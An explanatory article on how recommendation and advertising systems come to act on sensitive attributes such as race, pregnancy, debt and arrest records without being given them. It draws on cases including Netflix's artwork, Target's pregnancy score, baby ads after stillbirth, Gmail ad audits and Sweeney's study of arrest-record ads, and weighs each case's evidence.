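# How recommendation and advertising systems come to act on sensitive attributes they were never given

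## How a system can act on an attribute it was never given

Recommendation and advertising systems choose which film, post, product or advertisement each person sees. Companies train them on records of past behavior to increase a measured quantity, such as clicks. Often the system has no field for whether a user is pregnant, in debt or facing a criminal charge, and some companies deliberately leave out race and gender. Users can still see different things depending on these attributes. Computer scientists, actuaries and lawyers have studied how this happens, mostly under the name "proxy discrimination".

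### The Netflix posters

On October 18, 2018, the writer Stacia L. Brown asked other Black Netflix users whether their home pages looked like hers. Her poster for *Like Father*, which stars the white actors Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, showed two Black supporting actors who she estimated had about ten minutes of screen time. TheWrap's *Netflix Denies Serving Up Posters Based on User's Race* (2018) lists further examples from her account, including a *Love Actually* poster with Chiwetel Ejiofor. Netflix replied that it does not ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity and so cannot use them, and that it personalizes images by viewing history alone.

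The complaint and the reply can both be true. Ten months earlier, Netflix engineers Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues had described the image selector in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*. In their example, someone who watches many Uma Thurman films will probably respond to a *Pulp Fiction* image with Thurman in it, and a John Travolta fan to one with Travolta. If the selector uses a pattern across many films instead of a single actor, a member who often watches films with Black leads gets images of Black actors. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* concludes that targeting by race can emerge in this case from personalizing by viewing history, because behavior correlates with race to some degree.

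It is less certain that the pattern did emerge. The evidence consists of screenshots from people who already suspected it, with no count of how often white members saw the same images. Axios' *The pitfalls of online personalization* (2018) left open whether the algorithm had picked up a preference for minority actors. Netflix's reply mentioned only viewing history, while its engineers, Chandrashekar and colleagues, also list country, language, device and time of day among the signals such a selector can use, though neither account includes race.

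### The terms

Race is a *sensitive attribute*, a fact about a person that the law protects or that people normally keep confidential. Other examples are pregnancy, illness, debt and a criminal charge. The image selector is an *optimizer*, a system that adjusts its choices to raise a measured quantity, called its *objective*. For Netflix, the objective is that the member plays the title and does not abandon it soon after.

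A *proxy* is an input that carries information about an attribute the system was not given. *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), a study of an audience-building tool at Facebook, gives the example of zip code, which is a proxy for race in the United States because of housing segregation. Often each input reveals little about an attribute but many together reveal a lot, a pattern called *redundant encoding*, so removing any one input changes little. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) says that after months or years of online activity, a person's membership in a group may be "embedded holographically in the history". It argues that deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that someone is gay. It adds that such an encoding can have a discriminatory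 effect even if nobody knows it exists.

Netflix's defense appeals to a policy that researchers call *fairness through unawareness*: preventing discrimination by keeping the sensitive attribute out of the inputs. Under this notion a decision system counts as fair if its data do not include demographics and its predictions make no explicit use of them, according to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), which judges the policy generally insufficient because of proxies. (The policy also has defenders, whose arguments come later.)

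### How a ranker works

Feeds, film recommendations and ads work in much the same way. The system logs what people do, predicts how they will respond to each option, ranks the options, shows the top-ranked ones and trains again on the results.

Recommendation and advertising systems rely mainly on logs of what users do. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Age, gender and location help a platform most when a user has just joined. They quickly become less important once the user has a history, so a company that never collects them loses little accuracy.

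A model uses the log to predict responses, roughly by checking how similar users responded to similar items. To calculate similarity, it gives every user and every item an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned from behavior. Users with similar histories get similar lists. The idea spread after Netflix opened a contest in 2006 and released 100 million ratings by half a million users for it. The successful method, matrix factorization, uses only the table of who rated what. It finds a few numbers per film and a few per user that, when combined, approximately reproduce the table. One of these numbers may turn out to track how funny a film is, even though nobody supplied that label and the algorithm doesn't need it to predict well.

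Current systems do the same at a larger scale. In the documentation for its "For You" feed, X (2026) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post, it estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, from liking the post to reporting it. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature. Engineers therefore don't decide which parts of a person's history should count, and have no occasion to notice that some part of it stands in for religion or illness.

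To rank posts, X multiplies each probability by a weight, positive for a like and negative for a block, then adds the results and sorts the posts by the total. Netflix's selector picks the image with the highest predicted probability of a play, but it also makes some choices at random. Slides from a Netflix talk at the software conference QCon (2018) describe a basic version in which the system shows a random image with a small fixed probability and the personalized one otherwise.

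The random choices matter because the next version of the model is trained on users' logged responses, and a member can respond only to an image that the system showed. Chandrashekar and colleagues call this a closed loop. Without some randomness, the system would have no data on how that member responds to the alternatives, and an early tilt toward one group could persist because there would be no data to correct it.

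In advertising, the advertiser chooses who may see an ad (*targeting*), and the platform chooses which of those people actually see it (*delivery*). *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an experimental study of Facebook's ad delivery, explains that advertisers on Facebook also choose an objective, such as views, clicks or sales, and bid on it. The platform holds an auction for every free ad slot. On Instagram, which belongs to the same company, an ad's score depends on the bid, an estimate of how likely the user is to take the action the advertiser wants, and a measure of the ad's quality, so the highest bid does not always win. An advertiser can therefore target everybody and still reach an audience with a strong *skew*, meaning a difference between groups in how often they see the ad.

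### A worked example

A hypothetical platform has 10,000 users, 5% of whom face a criminal charge. The platform has no record of charges, but it logs three browsing signals, for example a visit to a page on court procedure, a search about bail and a visit to an article on suspended licenses. Each signal occurs in 40% of the users who face a charge and in 10% of the others, independently within each group. A defense lawyer buys an ad, targets all 10,000 users and chooses clicks as the objective. When shown the ad, 10% of the users facing a charge click on it, compared with 0.1% of the others.

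No single signal gives a person away. Of the 1,150 users who show any particular one, 200 face a charge, or 17%. The combination is far more telling. All three signals occur together in 500 × 0.4³ = 32 of the users facing a charge and in 9,500 × 0.1³ = 9.5 of the others. The same calculation for every group gives these averages:

| Signals shown | Users | Facing a charge | Share facing a charge | Click rate |
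|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,033.5 | 108 | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| One | 2,524.5 | 216 | 8.6% | 0.95% |
| Two | 400.5 | 144 | 36% | 3.7% |
| Three | 41.5 | 32 | 77% | 7.7% |

The platform has data on the signals and the clicks, but not the court records. It shows the ad to everyone for a while and finds that users with all three signals click about thirty times as often as users with none. From then on it ranks users by predicted click rate. Suppose the lawyer's budget covers 442 more views, enough for everyone with two or three signals. Then 176 of the 442 viewers face a charge. People facing a charge make up 5% of the users but 40% of this audience, and they are more than twelve times as likely as other users to see the ad. The platform gets about 18 clicks from those views, compared with fewer than three from 442 users chosen at random, so it has a strong incentive to deliver the ad this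 way.

The ad also misses 324 of the 500 people facing a charge and reaches 266 who face none. Someone who sees the ad on the screen of one of those 266 might wrongly conclude that the person faces a charge.

The example has unrealistically few users and signals. With 10,000 users, the platform would get about three clicks from the top group, too few to learn from, but with ten million it would get over three thousand. With only three signals, deleting one would help somewhat, because 46% of users who show the other two face a charge, compared with 77% of those who show all three. With six signals of the same strength, 99.5% of users who show all six face a charge. If one is deleted, the share among users who show the remaining five is still 98%. Such users are rare, but a large platform has many of them, and it logs far more than six things.

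### The identity behind the example

The arithmetic is a case of a general rule. Let X stand for the inputs, A for the attribute left out, and Y for the response, which is 1 for a click and 0 for none. The best prediction from X alone, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is E[Y | X], the average response of people with those inputs. Probability theory allows one to split that average by the values a that the attribute can take:

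E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(a | X) · E[Y | X, a]

Each term on the right multiplies the average response of people with inputs X and attribute value a by the probability that a person with inputs X has that value. For users with three signals, the sum is 0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 0.1%, or about 7.7%. The best prediction without the attribute therefore already accounts for how likely each value of the attribute is.

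Actuaries have studied this because European law forbids insurers to price by gender. They call E[Y | X] the "unawareness price". Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) point out in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* that its definition implicitly includes an inference about the protected characteristic. They propose replacing the weights P(a | X) with weights that are the same for everyone, such as each group's share of the population. On the invented platform, this would give all 10,000 users a predicted click rate of 0.6%, because the entire spread from 0.25% to 7.7% comes from the weights.

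The identity holds for every attribute, even star sign, because it is a way of rewriting an average. It therefore doesn't show that a system has inferred the attribute. A program can get the 7.7% by counting clicks per group, without computing the 77%.

The weights also make no difference when the response does not depend on the attribute once X is known. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) constructs a case in which the inputs are associated with the protected characteristic but claims depend only on the inputs. From an actuarial viewpoint, the resulting prices do not discriminate. The lawyer's ad could work the same way. Suppose people click because they are reading about courts, whether or not they face a charge, and the click rates by number of signals are the same as in the table. The platform would make the same predictions and deliver the ad to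 the same 442 people, 176 of them facing a charge, so the audience would be just as skewed. Neither the platform, using its own logs, nor an outsider who saw only the audience could tell whether the charge itself explained the clicks.

Finally, the identity describes the best possible prediction, and real models fall short of it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of an attribute that depends on the product of two inputs. A model that can only add its inputs together will predict this attribute poorly, but a more powerful model would not have this limitation.

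### Four claims

The literature tends to describe all this with verbs borrowed from detective work. Models end up "effectively reconstructing the forbidden attribute" in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025). Sapiezynski and colleagues write that a model will reconstruct removed information if it is pertinent to the task. As a description of what comes out of the system this is fair. As a description of what goes on inside, it goes beyond what the identity can support, and in a newspaper it easily turns into an accusation that the company was looking for the attribute. At least four claims are in play:

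1. The attribute can be predicted from the data.
2. Someone set out to predict it.
3. The system acts differently according to it.
4. The system represents it internally.

Predictability is the weakest of them. Tschantz, who compares the definitions of "proxy" in earlier work, calls it capacity and warns that almost any two interesting variables are predictable from each other to some degree. A test for the sickle-cell gene variant correlates with race, yet it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anemia. To establish predictability, a researcher needs a data set that includes the attribute and a model that predicts it better than chance, but this doesn't show what any deployed system does.

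Intent depends on what people meant to do, and the evidence for it is in documents, testimony and product names. A retailer that builds a pregnancy score intends to act on pregnancy. Nobody at the invented platform ever thought about criminal charges, so there was no intent to act on them.

Different treatment is what the affected person experiences. The usual evidence for it is an *audit*, in which researchers test the system from outside by varying its inputs and recording its outputs. Different treatment can occur even if nothing in the system tracks the attribute. According to *Discrimination through optimization*, an advertiser with a small budget may lose the auctions for users whom other advertisers value highly. If those users are mostly of one sex, the ad goes mostly to the other.

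Internal representation is the hardest to establish because it requires access to the model. Researchers with access can train a *probe*, a simple model meant to predict the attribute from the larger model's internal numbers, but they disagree about what a successful probe proves. The invented platform keeps a table of click rates by number of signals, and no entry stands for a charge. A neural network trained on the same clicks might or might not form an internal quantity that does.

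Each case in the following sections gets a separate verdict on all four. The verdict on the Netflix posters is mixed. Viewing history probably predicts race to some extent, although Netflix has published no figures. Nothing suggests that anyone there set out to predict it, and judging by the engineers' description, they had no reason to. The screenshots make different treatment plausible but don't measure it. Neither the complaint nor the denial offers any evidence about what the model's internal numbers contain.

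## Pregnancy inferred from shopping and browsing

### Target's pregnancy score

The American retail chain Target set out to predict pregnancy, whereas nobody at Netflix seems to have set out to predict race. In 2002, two marketing employees asked Andrew Pole, a statistician who had just joined Target, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she didn't want the company to know. The journalist Charles Duhigg told the story in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), an article in the New York Times Magazine.

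Target's marketers wanted to reach women in the second trimester because shopping habits, which are usually hard to change, loosen around the birth of a child. Birth records are usually public, so retailers send competing offers once the baby arrives. Marketplace's *The algorithm knows you have a baby, and it will exploit that* (2026) reports that advertisers still pursue new parents because they have weak brand loyalty.

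Target already linked each shopper's purchases, coupons and website visits to a single ID number. Its only record of who was pregnant came from women who had signed up for its baby-shower registry and given their due dates. Pole could use these women as labeled examples, looking at what they bought at each stage of pregnancy and searching for the same pattern among other shoppers. The registered women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. They stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks, and bought scent-free soap and extra-large bags of cotton balls close to delivery.

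Pole could combine a shopper's purchases of about 25 products to give her a pregnancy score and estimate her due date to within a small window. Buying lotion alone is weak evidence of pregnancy because many people buy it. He applied the model to every regular female shopper in the national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

Duhigg reports no test of how often the score was right. The only probability in the article, 87%, is for a shopper whom a Target employee invented as an illustration. The registry is also a limited source of labels, because women who announce a pregnancy to a shop may not buy the same things as women who are hiding one.

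Eric Siegel, who runs the conference where Pole presented the project in 2010, points out that marketing models normally predict what people will buy (Piatetsky, 2014, *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*). Pole's model instead predicted whether a customer was pregnant, which would in turn predict many purchases. A system trained on clicks or sales predicts those directly, so nobody has to specify pregnancy as something to predict.

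Target then tested mailings on a random sample of women from the list, and some reacted badly. The company began to mix in products it knew pregnant women would not buy, placing a lawn mower next to diapers and wineglasses next to infant clothes. An executive told Duhigg that women used the coupons as long as they did not think Target had spied on them. Duhigg writes that sales of baby products then rose sharply, but Target publishes no figures for that division. The growth he cites, from $44 billion in 2002 to $67 billion in 2010, is for the whole company.

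Target told Duhigg that almost all his statements contained inaccuracies but declined to identify any. The evidence of intent is still about as strong as such evidence gets, because Pole, who built the model, described it on the record and at a public conference. The project's purpose was to treat pregnant shoppers differently. The model also represents pregnancy internally, since Pole designed it to give each shopper a score that stands for pregnancy.

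### The father in Minneapolis

The best-known part of the story has much weaker support. According to Duhigg, about a year after Pole built the model, a man walked into a Target store outside Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs addressed to his daughter, who was still in high school. He asked whether the company was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. The manager apologized, then called a few days later to apologize again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August, and he apologized to the manager.

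Duhigg's source is an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. The father's words in the article appear to come from that employee, since Duhigg mentions no interview with the father or his daughter. The article doesn't confirm that Pole's model had selected the daughter for the mailing. Forbes nevertheless ran a headline saying that Target had figured out the pregnancy before her father did, and the press repeated it widely. Details also changed in the retelling. The AI Incident Database's *Target pregnancy prediction algorithm* puts the family in Atlanta, where the invented shopper in Duhigg's article lives.

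Siegel thinks the model probably had nothing to do with the coupons. He argues that Target disguised its baby offers, so a mailing based on the score should not have alarmed the father, and that the daughter may have landed in the wrong marketing segment by accident. This argument depends on dates that Duhigg doesn't give. If Target started disguising the offers after the father's visit, the coupons could have come from the model.

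In a Financial Times article that Piatetsky quotes, Kaiser Fung suggests another reason for the mixed offers: Target knew that many recipients weren't pregnant. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose 2% of 100,000 shoppers are pregnant, and the score flags 80% of them along with 5% of the others. The list then contains 1,600 pregnant women and 4,900 who aren't pregnant. Although about three-quarters of the list is wrong, a woman on it is about twelve times as likely to be pregnant as the average shopper, which is accurate enough for a coupon campaign. Among tens of thousands of mailings, a few will reach a pregnant teenager whose father doesn't know, however the recipients are chosen, and only those cases get reported.

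### What Facebook Likes reveal

Target did not publish the accuracy of its pregnancy predictions, so the standard measurement of what can be inferred from ordinary behavior comes from academic research. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a Facebook app with personality tests. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each, which are public endorsements of pages about music, brands, films and other topics.

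The method resembles matrix factorization at Netflix. The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then compressed each row into 100 numbers (30 for a few traits with little data). They trained a simple regression to predict each trait from those numbers and tested it on users left out of the training. The labels came from profiles, surveys and, for ethnicity, the researchers' own inspection of profile pictures.

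| Groups compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| African Americans and white Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| Single or in a relationship; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65–73% |
| Parents separated or together until the user was 21 | 60% |

These percentages are the chance that the model, given one random user from each group, ranks the two correctly, so guessing would score 50%. They are not the share of people the model would label correctly in a larger group. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flags half of the gay men also flags about 5% of the straight men. Of 10,000 men, it would flag 215 who are gay and about 460 who are not.

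Fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions drew on popular pages that each carried a little information, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Because of this redundant encoding, in which many pages carry information about the same attribute, a user who avoids the explicit pages gains little protection. Even a single random Like gave better predictions than chance, and additional Likes improved them by diminishing amounts.

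The study shows only that traits can be predicted from Likes. Like Pole, the researchers had labels and set out to predict them, and they did not examine what Facebook's own systems do with Likes. They did not test pregnancy either, though they cite Target's offers as an example of the danger and warn that even a wrong guess could have tragic results for an unmarried woman. Accuracy was lower for relationship status than for gender, possibly because relationships change, which is relevant to pregnancy because it is also temporary. Likes accumulate over years, and the researchers suggest that they may be suited only to predicting long-term happiness, not passing moods.

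### Baby ads after a loss

The browsing history from a pregnancy remains even if the pregnancy ends suddenly. In late 2018 Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the Washington Post, had a stillborn son. She kept seeing baby ads, and in December she published an open letter to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and the credit bureau Experian.

She did not dispute that the companies could know she was pregnant. She had used the hashtag #30weekspregnant, and the charity Tommy's recounts in *How to stop pregnancy ads following you after a loss* that she had clicked on maternity-wear ads once or twice. She complained that later signals had no effect. CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies when baby ads continued* quotes her search for "baby not moving". The BBC's *Bereaved mother criticises Facebook over baby ads* also mentions her three days of silence and her announcement containing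 the word "stillborn".

Brockell also wrote that when she hid an ad and gave "It's not relevant to me" as the reason, the algorithm inferred that she had given birth and sent ads for nursing bras and strollers. She based this on a change in the ads, and no company confirmed it. A system that counted forward from an estimated due date could have produced the same sequence.

The BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* (October 2025) reports that Hayley Dawe, who had lost twins, filmed four pregnancy ads in just over 20 seconds of her Facebook feed. *Together for change* describes an undated Tommy's poll of people who had been through a miscarriage or stillbirth, in which 57% said that online pregnancy ads had upset them.

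These accounts show that the ads reach bereaved women and hurt them. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because none compares a bereaved woman's feed with that of a similar woman who was never pregnant. Some of the ads might come from an advertiser who targets all women of a certain age. Some of the messages, such as a pregnancy app's weekly updates on the baby's size, involve no optimizer, since an app can schedule them with a calendar. A woman who had miscarried told a University of Michigan researcher that she had no way to stop these updates (Medical Xpress, 2021).

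### Why the ads continue

For ads that a platform does choose by predicted response, the delay occurs because the platform learns little when someone ignores an ad. Most people ignore most ads, including ads for things they want.

Suppose a platform has a group of users with a long history of pregnancy-related browsing, and a quarter of them have since had a pregnancy loss. About one in four American pregnancies ends in loss, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Pregnancy apps and online spaces fail to support individuals grieving* (2021). Baby ads get clicks from 2% of the users who are still expecting or have a baby and from 0.1% of those who had a loss. The best alternative ad gets 0.5% from both. The predicted click rate for a baby ad across the group is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 0.1%, or about 1.5%, so the platform shows everyone in the group baby ads.

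Each ignored ad slightly raises the estimated probability of a loss. The odds that the user is still expecting or has a baby start at 3 to 1, and each ignored ad multiplies them by 0.98/0.999. The prediction drops below 0.5% only after 127 ignored ads. At five a day, this takes almost a month, even for a platform that does the calculation perfectly. It takes longer if a smaller share of the group has had a loss.

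One distinctive signal would work much faster. If a certain search is twenty times as common among the bereaved, it immediately cuts the odds that a woman is still pregnant from 3 to 0.15, and the baby ads stop. But a system trained on clicks has to learn what that search means from the later clicks of other people who made it, and there are few of them. Signals such as silence or crying emoji have many other causes. Women who look for support often do so in pregnancy forums, which adds to the evidence that they are pregnant. The platform has some incentive to learn, since it wastes ad slots on people who won't click. But its objective doesn't include distress, so an upsetting ad is penalized no more than a boring one.

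*Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* (Golpayegani, 2021) observes that ads persist even after women search for symptoms of pregnancy loss or join support groups whose names clearly refer to it. The paper also notes that no research had addressed how a system should behave once it detects a loss.

Ad networks sometimes receive pregnancy information directly from apps. For *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?*, Jo, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran scripted sessions on 20 Android fertility and pregnancy apps in October 2025 and examined the traffic to advertising services. Five apps sent enough data to show what the user was doing in the app. Two of them, BabyCenter and What to Expect, sent health details such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age, and the researchers confirmed this in the apps' code.

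What to Expect also revealed a pregnancy loss, apparently by accident. When the researchers recorded a loss, the app left blank a field that normally describes the user's stage, perhaps to keep the loss private. Few other user actions left that field blank, so the blank identified the loss. Another field contained the week of pregnancy, 17, which showed roughly when the loss occurred. The study did not examine which ads followed, so it does not show whether any ad network used the signal to show or withhold ads for baby products.

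### What users can do about it

Facebook's advertising chief, Rob Goldman, apologized to Brockell and told her about a setting that hides ads on painful topics, including parenting, but admitted it needed improvement. She tried it and then saw an ad suggesting adoption.

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested the current version of that setting, "See less", at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They recruited 110 parents of young children and had 46 of them, chosen at random, apply it to parenting. Over about two weeks, the share of parenting ads fell from 16% to 14% for those 46 and rose from 13% to 19% for the rest. This difference is in the direction expected if the setting works. It was not statistically significant, but with at most 22 ads per person, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

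Among those who used the setting, the share of parenting ads rose from 16% to 18% for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 19% to 4% for everyone else. This difference met the study's lenient threshold for significance. The researchers' explanation is that Meta built the control for a time when advertisers picked interest categories. Its newer tools find an audience from past purchases, browsing and the behavior of similar users, so someone who blocks a category can still be shown its ads because of their behavior. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. Their participants were parents of living children.

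Users' options have changed little since. In the 2026 BBC report *Meta baby ads are like 'a cot in your front room'*, Compton found that Meta's settings listed parenting as a topic but not pregnancy. Dawe marked ads as spam and still saw pregnancy promotions three weeks later. Arturo Bejar, a manager who left Meta in 2021, told the BBC that in his time the spam button "was not connected to anything". British users can pay £2.99 a month for a version without ads. Tanya O'Carroll, a British user, saw baby ads in 2017 before she had told people in her private life that she was pregnant. She later sued Facebook under data protection law and got it to stop targeting her with ads based on her personal data.

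On May 26, 2026, the British MP Michelle Welsh wrote to Meta asking it to meet bereaved families and make the ads easier to stop. Baby-loss charities and two royal medical colleges signed the letter. Meta replied that it takes the concerns seriously, that its systems "aren't perfect", and that it encourages people to opt out of certain categories. The Miscarriage Association's *Targeted advertising and how to stop it* suggests that people ask a relative or friend to carry out the steps if they find them too difficult.

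## Ads that follow illness, debt and legal trouble

### Tracing an ad to an email

The women who saw baby ads after a loss could not show what had caused the ads, because they had nothing to compare them with. Researchers can create a comparison by setting up accounts for invented people. *XRay*, a 2014 paper by Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues at Columbia University, describes a tool that does this for Gmail, where Google at that time chose ads partly by the content of a user's messages. The tool fills several accounts with different but overlapping selections of emails and records the ads in each. If an ad keeps appearing in accounts that contain an email about debt, and never in accounts without it, the debt email is probably the cause.

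Testing every combination of emails would take far too many accounts, so XRay places the emails at random. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each account gets each email, and an ad appears in ten accounts. An unrelated email has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten. With 50 unrelated emails, the chance that at least one is in all ten is about 5%. Doubling the number of emails roughly doubles this chance, but one more account with the ad halves it. The number of accounts needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of emails. In the Gmail tests, it rose from 8 accounts for two emails to 21 for 51.

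In practice, an ad meant for one email misses some accounts that contain it and strays into some that don't. XRay allows for this by estimating two probabilities from the data: p, that an account with the right email shows the ad, and q, that an account without it does. If *a* accounts have both the email and the ad, *b* have only the email, *c* only the ad and *d* neither, the probability of that pattern is

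pᵃ (1 − p)ᵇ qᶜ (1 − q)ᵈ

XRay calculates the probability that the ad is related to each email, compares the results with the probability that it is related to none of them, and picks the most likely explanation.

XRay was hard to check because Google did not reveal why it showed an ad. The team bought four ads, for keywords such as "falconry", and XRay traced all four to the right email. For other advertisers' ads, team members read the ad and the email and decided whether they matched. By their judgment, 121 of the 193 ads in a test with 20 emails were targeted. XRay found 109 of them, and more than 84% of the links it reported were correct.

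### What the sensitive emails attracted

The team then wrote emails made up of a few keywords each on subjects such as cancer, divorce and debt. The one on depression contained "depression", "depressed" and "sad". These are some of the ads that XRay linked to them:

| Email | Ad | Accounts with the email, among those that saw the ad | Times the ad appeared beside that email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | "Shamanic healing over the phone" | 16 of 16 | 117 of 117 |
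| Divorce | A law firm "helping good people thru bad times" | 10 of 10 | 94 of 94 |
| Debt | $50 gift card for a Toyota test drive | 7 of 7 | 58 of 65 |
| Debt | Credit card search | 9 of 9 | 151 of 2,358 |

A page of examples from Columbia University includes ads for car loans. One ad promising "100% acceptance" to people with bad credit was associated with an email about loans, and many similar offers were associated with words such as "debt" and "borrow".

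The telephone healer's ad appeared only beside the depression email, so Google may have matched it to the message on the screen without keeping any record about the user. Every account that was shown the credit card ad contained the debt email, but 94% of the time the ad appeared beside some other message, so the debt email was affecting which ads the user saw throughout the inbox.

Lécuyer and colleagues present these results as anecdotes and say that firm conclusions would need a much larger experiment. XRay gives no measure of statistical confidence for any single match, and among hundreds of ads a few will match some email by chance.

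### Sunlight and Google's stated ban

Within months, Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues ran the larger experiment, reported in *Sunlight* (2015). They distributed more than 300 emails among 119 Gmail accounts, giving each account a 20% chance of receiving each email, and collected ads for 33 days in late 2014.

Sunlight uses some of the accounts to find which email may cause an ad, and the rest to test that link. If an ad appears in ten of the test accounts and all ten contain that email, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Because the tool tests so many ads, it applies a stricter threshold, chosen so that no more than 5% of the links it reports should be false.

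This caution has a cost, which the team measured on Amazon and YouTube, where the services themselves explain their recommendations:

| | Reported links that were correct | True links found |
|---|---|---|
| XRay, Amazon | 81% | 78% |
| Sunlight, Amazon | 100% | 46% |
| XRay, YouTube | 93% | 68% |
| Sunlight, YouTube | 100% | 52% |

Rare ads are the most likely to escape detection. An ad that appears in only three test accounts has a coincidence probability of at least 0.2³, or 0.8%, which is usually too high after correcting for multiple tests. Sunlight therefore gives good evidence that particular ads were targeted, but it can't show that no ads targeted a topic.

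Of 19,543 different Gmail ads, 2,890 passed the test. Some of them followed emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money trouble. Google said on a Gmail help page at the time that it would not target ads by any of these, using the phrase "sensitive financial categories" for money trouble. The results appear to contradict this. But the team calls the violations needles in a haystack, and no ads passed for several topics, including fatal diseases.

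### Bought or learned

A lender could have produced the car loan pattern by asking Google to show its ad to people whose emails mention debt. The lender could also have targeted everyone, and Google's system could have learned from past clicks that these people respond to offers of credit. The audit data would look the same in either case. Lecuyer and colleagues state that Sunlight can't show whether the advertiser or the ad network made a decision, or whether someone chose the audience deliberately or an algorithm selected it based on clicks. According to the Columbia page, XRay likewise cannot confirm that lenders meant to reach people in debt.

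Of the four claims, only different treatment has strong support, and that evidence comes from invented users, who may not resemble real ones. The question of intent remains open, and an outside audit can't examine the system's internal numbers. There was little doubt that Gmail could predict the topic, since it was written in the emails. Target had to infer pregnancy from purchases of lotion and cotton balls.

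A researcher can separate the two explanations by buying the ad herself. She then knows what targeting she asked for, so any further skew must arise in delivery. Researchers later used this design on Facebook to study race and gender in job and housing ads.

### Visitors to a rehab website

Ads can also follow illness through *remarketing*, in which an advertiser asks the network to show its ads to people who have visited its website. Remarketing requires no keyword and no learning from clicks.

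Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, probably found a case of ads following signs of illness. Their tool, AdFisher, sent 500 automated browsers to 100 popular websites about substance abuse while another 500 sat idle. All 1,000 then loaded a news site. Ads for a rehab center called Watershed made up 16% of the ads the first group saw, and the second group saw none. Google's Ad Settings page, where users could view the interests Google had inferred about them, was empty for all 1,000 browsers. The team found a significant difference between the groups in three further versions of the experiment.

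Datta and colleagues suspect remarketing because Watershed's own website was among the 100. If they are right, a visit to that one website triggered the ads, and Google did not need to infer an addiction. They still find this worrying for people who share a computer, and they think the ads violated Google's rule against remarketing based on health information. Visits to disability websites had a similar effect. The group that visited them saw more than 1,000 ads for mobility equipment, and the other group saw none. Visits to websites on infertility and mental disorders made no significant difference.

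A regulator can learn more than an outside researcher because it can question the company. In January 2014 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported on a man who had searched for devices to treat sleep apnea, a breathing disorder, and then saw ads for them on unrelated websites. The office got the same result in its own tests and found that Google's use of health information for these ads broke Canadian privacy law. The ads appeared because some advertisers were using remarketing in ways that Google's policy forbade but Google had failed to stop. Google acknowledged the violations and agreed to monitor advertisers more closely.

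The team also used AdFisher to test gender, which it entered directly on the Ad Settings page. Browsers set to male received ads for a "$200k+" executive job service 1,852 times, compared with 318 times for those set to female. When the team repeated the experiment two months later, the service had almost stopped advertising and there was no significant difference. The team could not determine whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them had caused the original gap. It thought Google had more likely "lost control over its massive, automated advertising system" than broken its own policies.

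### Arrest-record ads

Unlike the ads described so far, an ad about someone's arrest record can reach other people, such as an employer or landlord who looks up that person's name. When the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name, she saw an ad suggesting she had been arrested. She paid the advertiser, a seller of public records called Instant Checkmate, and found it had no arrest record under her name.

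For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) then searched for the full names of 2,184 real people on two websites that carried Google's ads. Earlier research had found each first name to be more common among either Black or white babies. She checked this against photographs, which showed a Black person for 88% of the names associated with Black babies and a white person for 96% of those associated with white babies.

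| Website | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 53 | 80% |

Both differences are statistically significant, but they are averages with many exceptions. On Reuters.com, 81% of the company's ads for people named Dustin mentioned an arrest, compared with 25% for people named Imani. The wording also did not depend on whether the person had been arrested. Searches for three women named Jill brought up neutral ads even though the company had arrest records under all three names.

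Sweeney leaves the cause open. Instant Checkmate may have supplied the arrest wording more often for Black-identifying names, or it may have supplied the same texts for all names. Google let advertisers submit several versions of an ad, gave each version the same weight at first, and then showed the ones that got more clicks more often. If people who searched for Black-identifying names clicked more on ads with the word "arrested", the system would have come to show those ads more often on such searches, without anyone at either company having to think about race.

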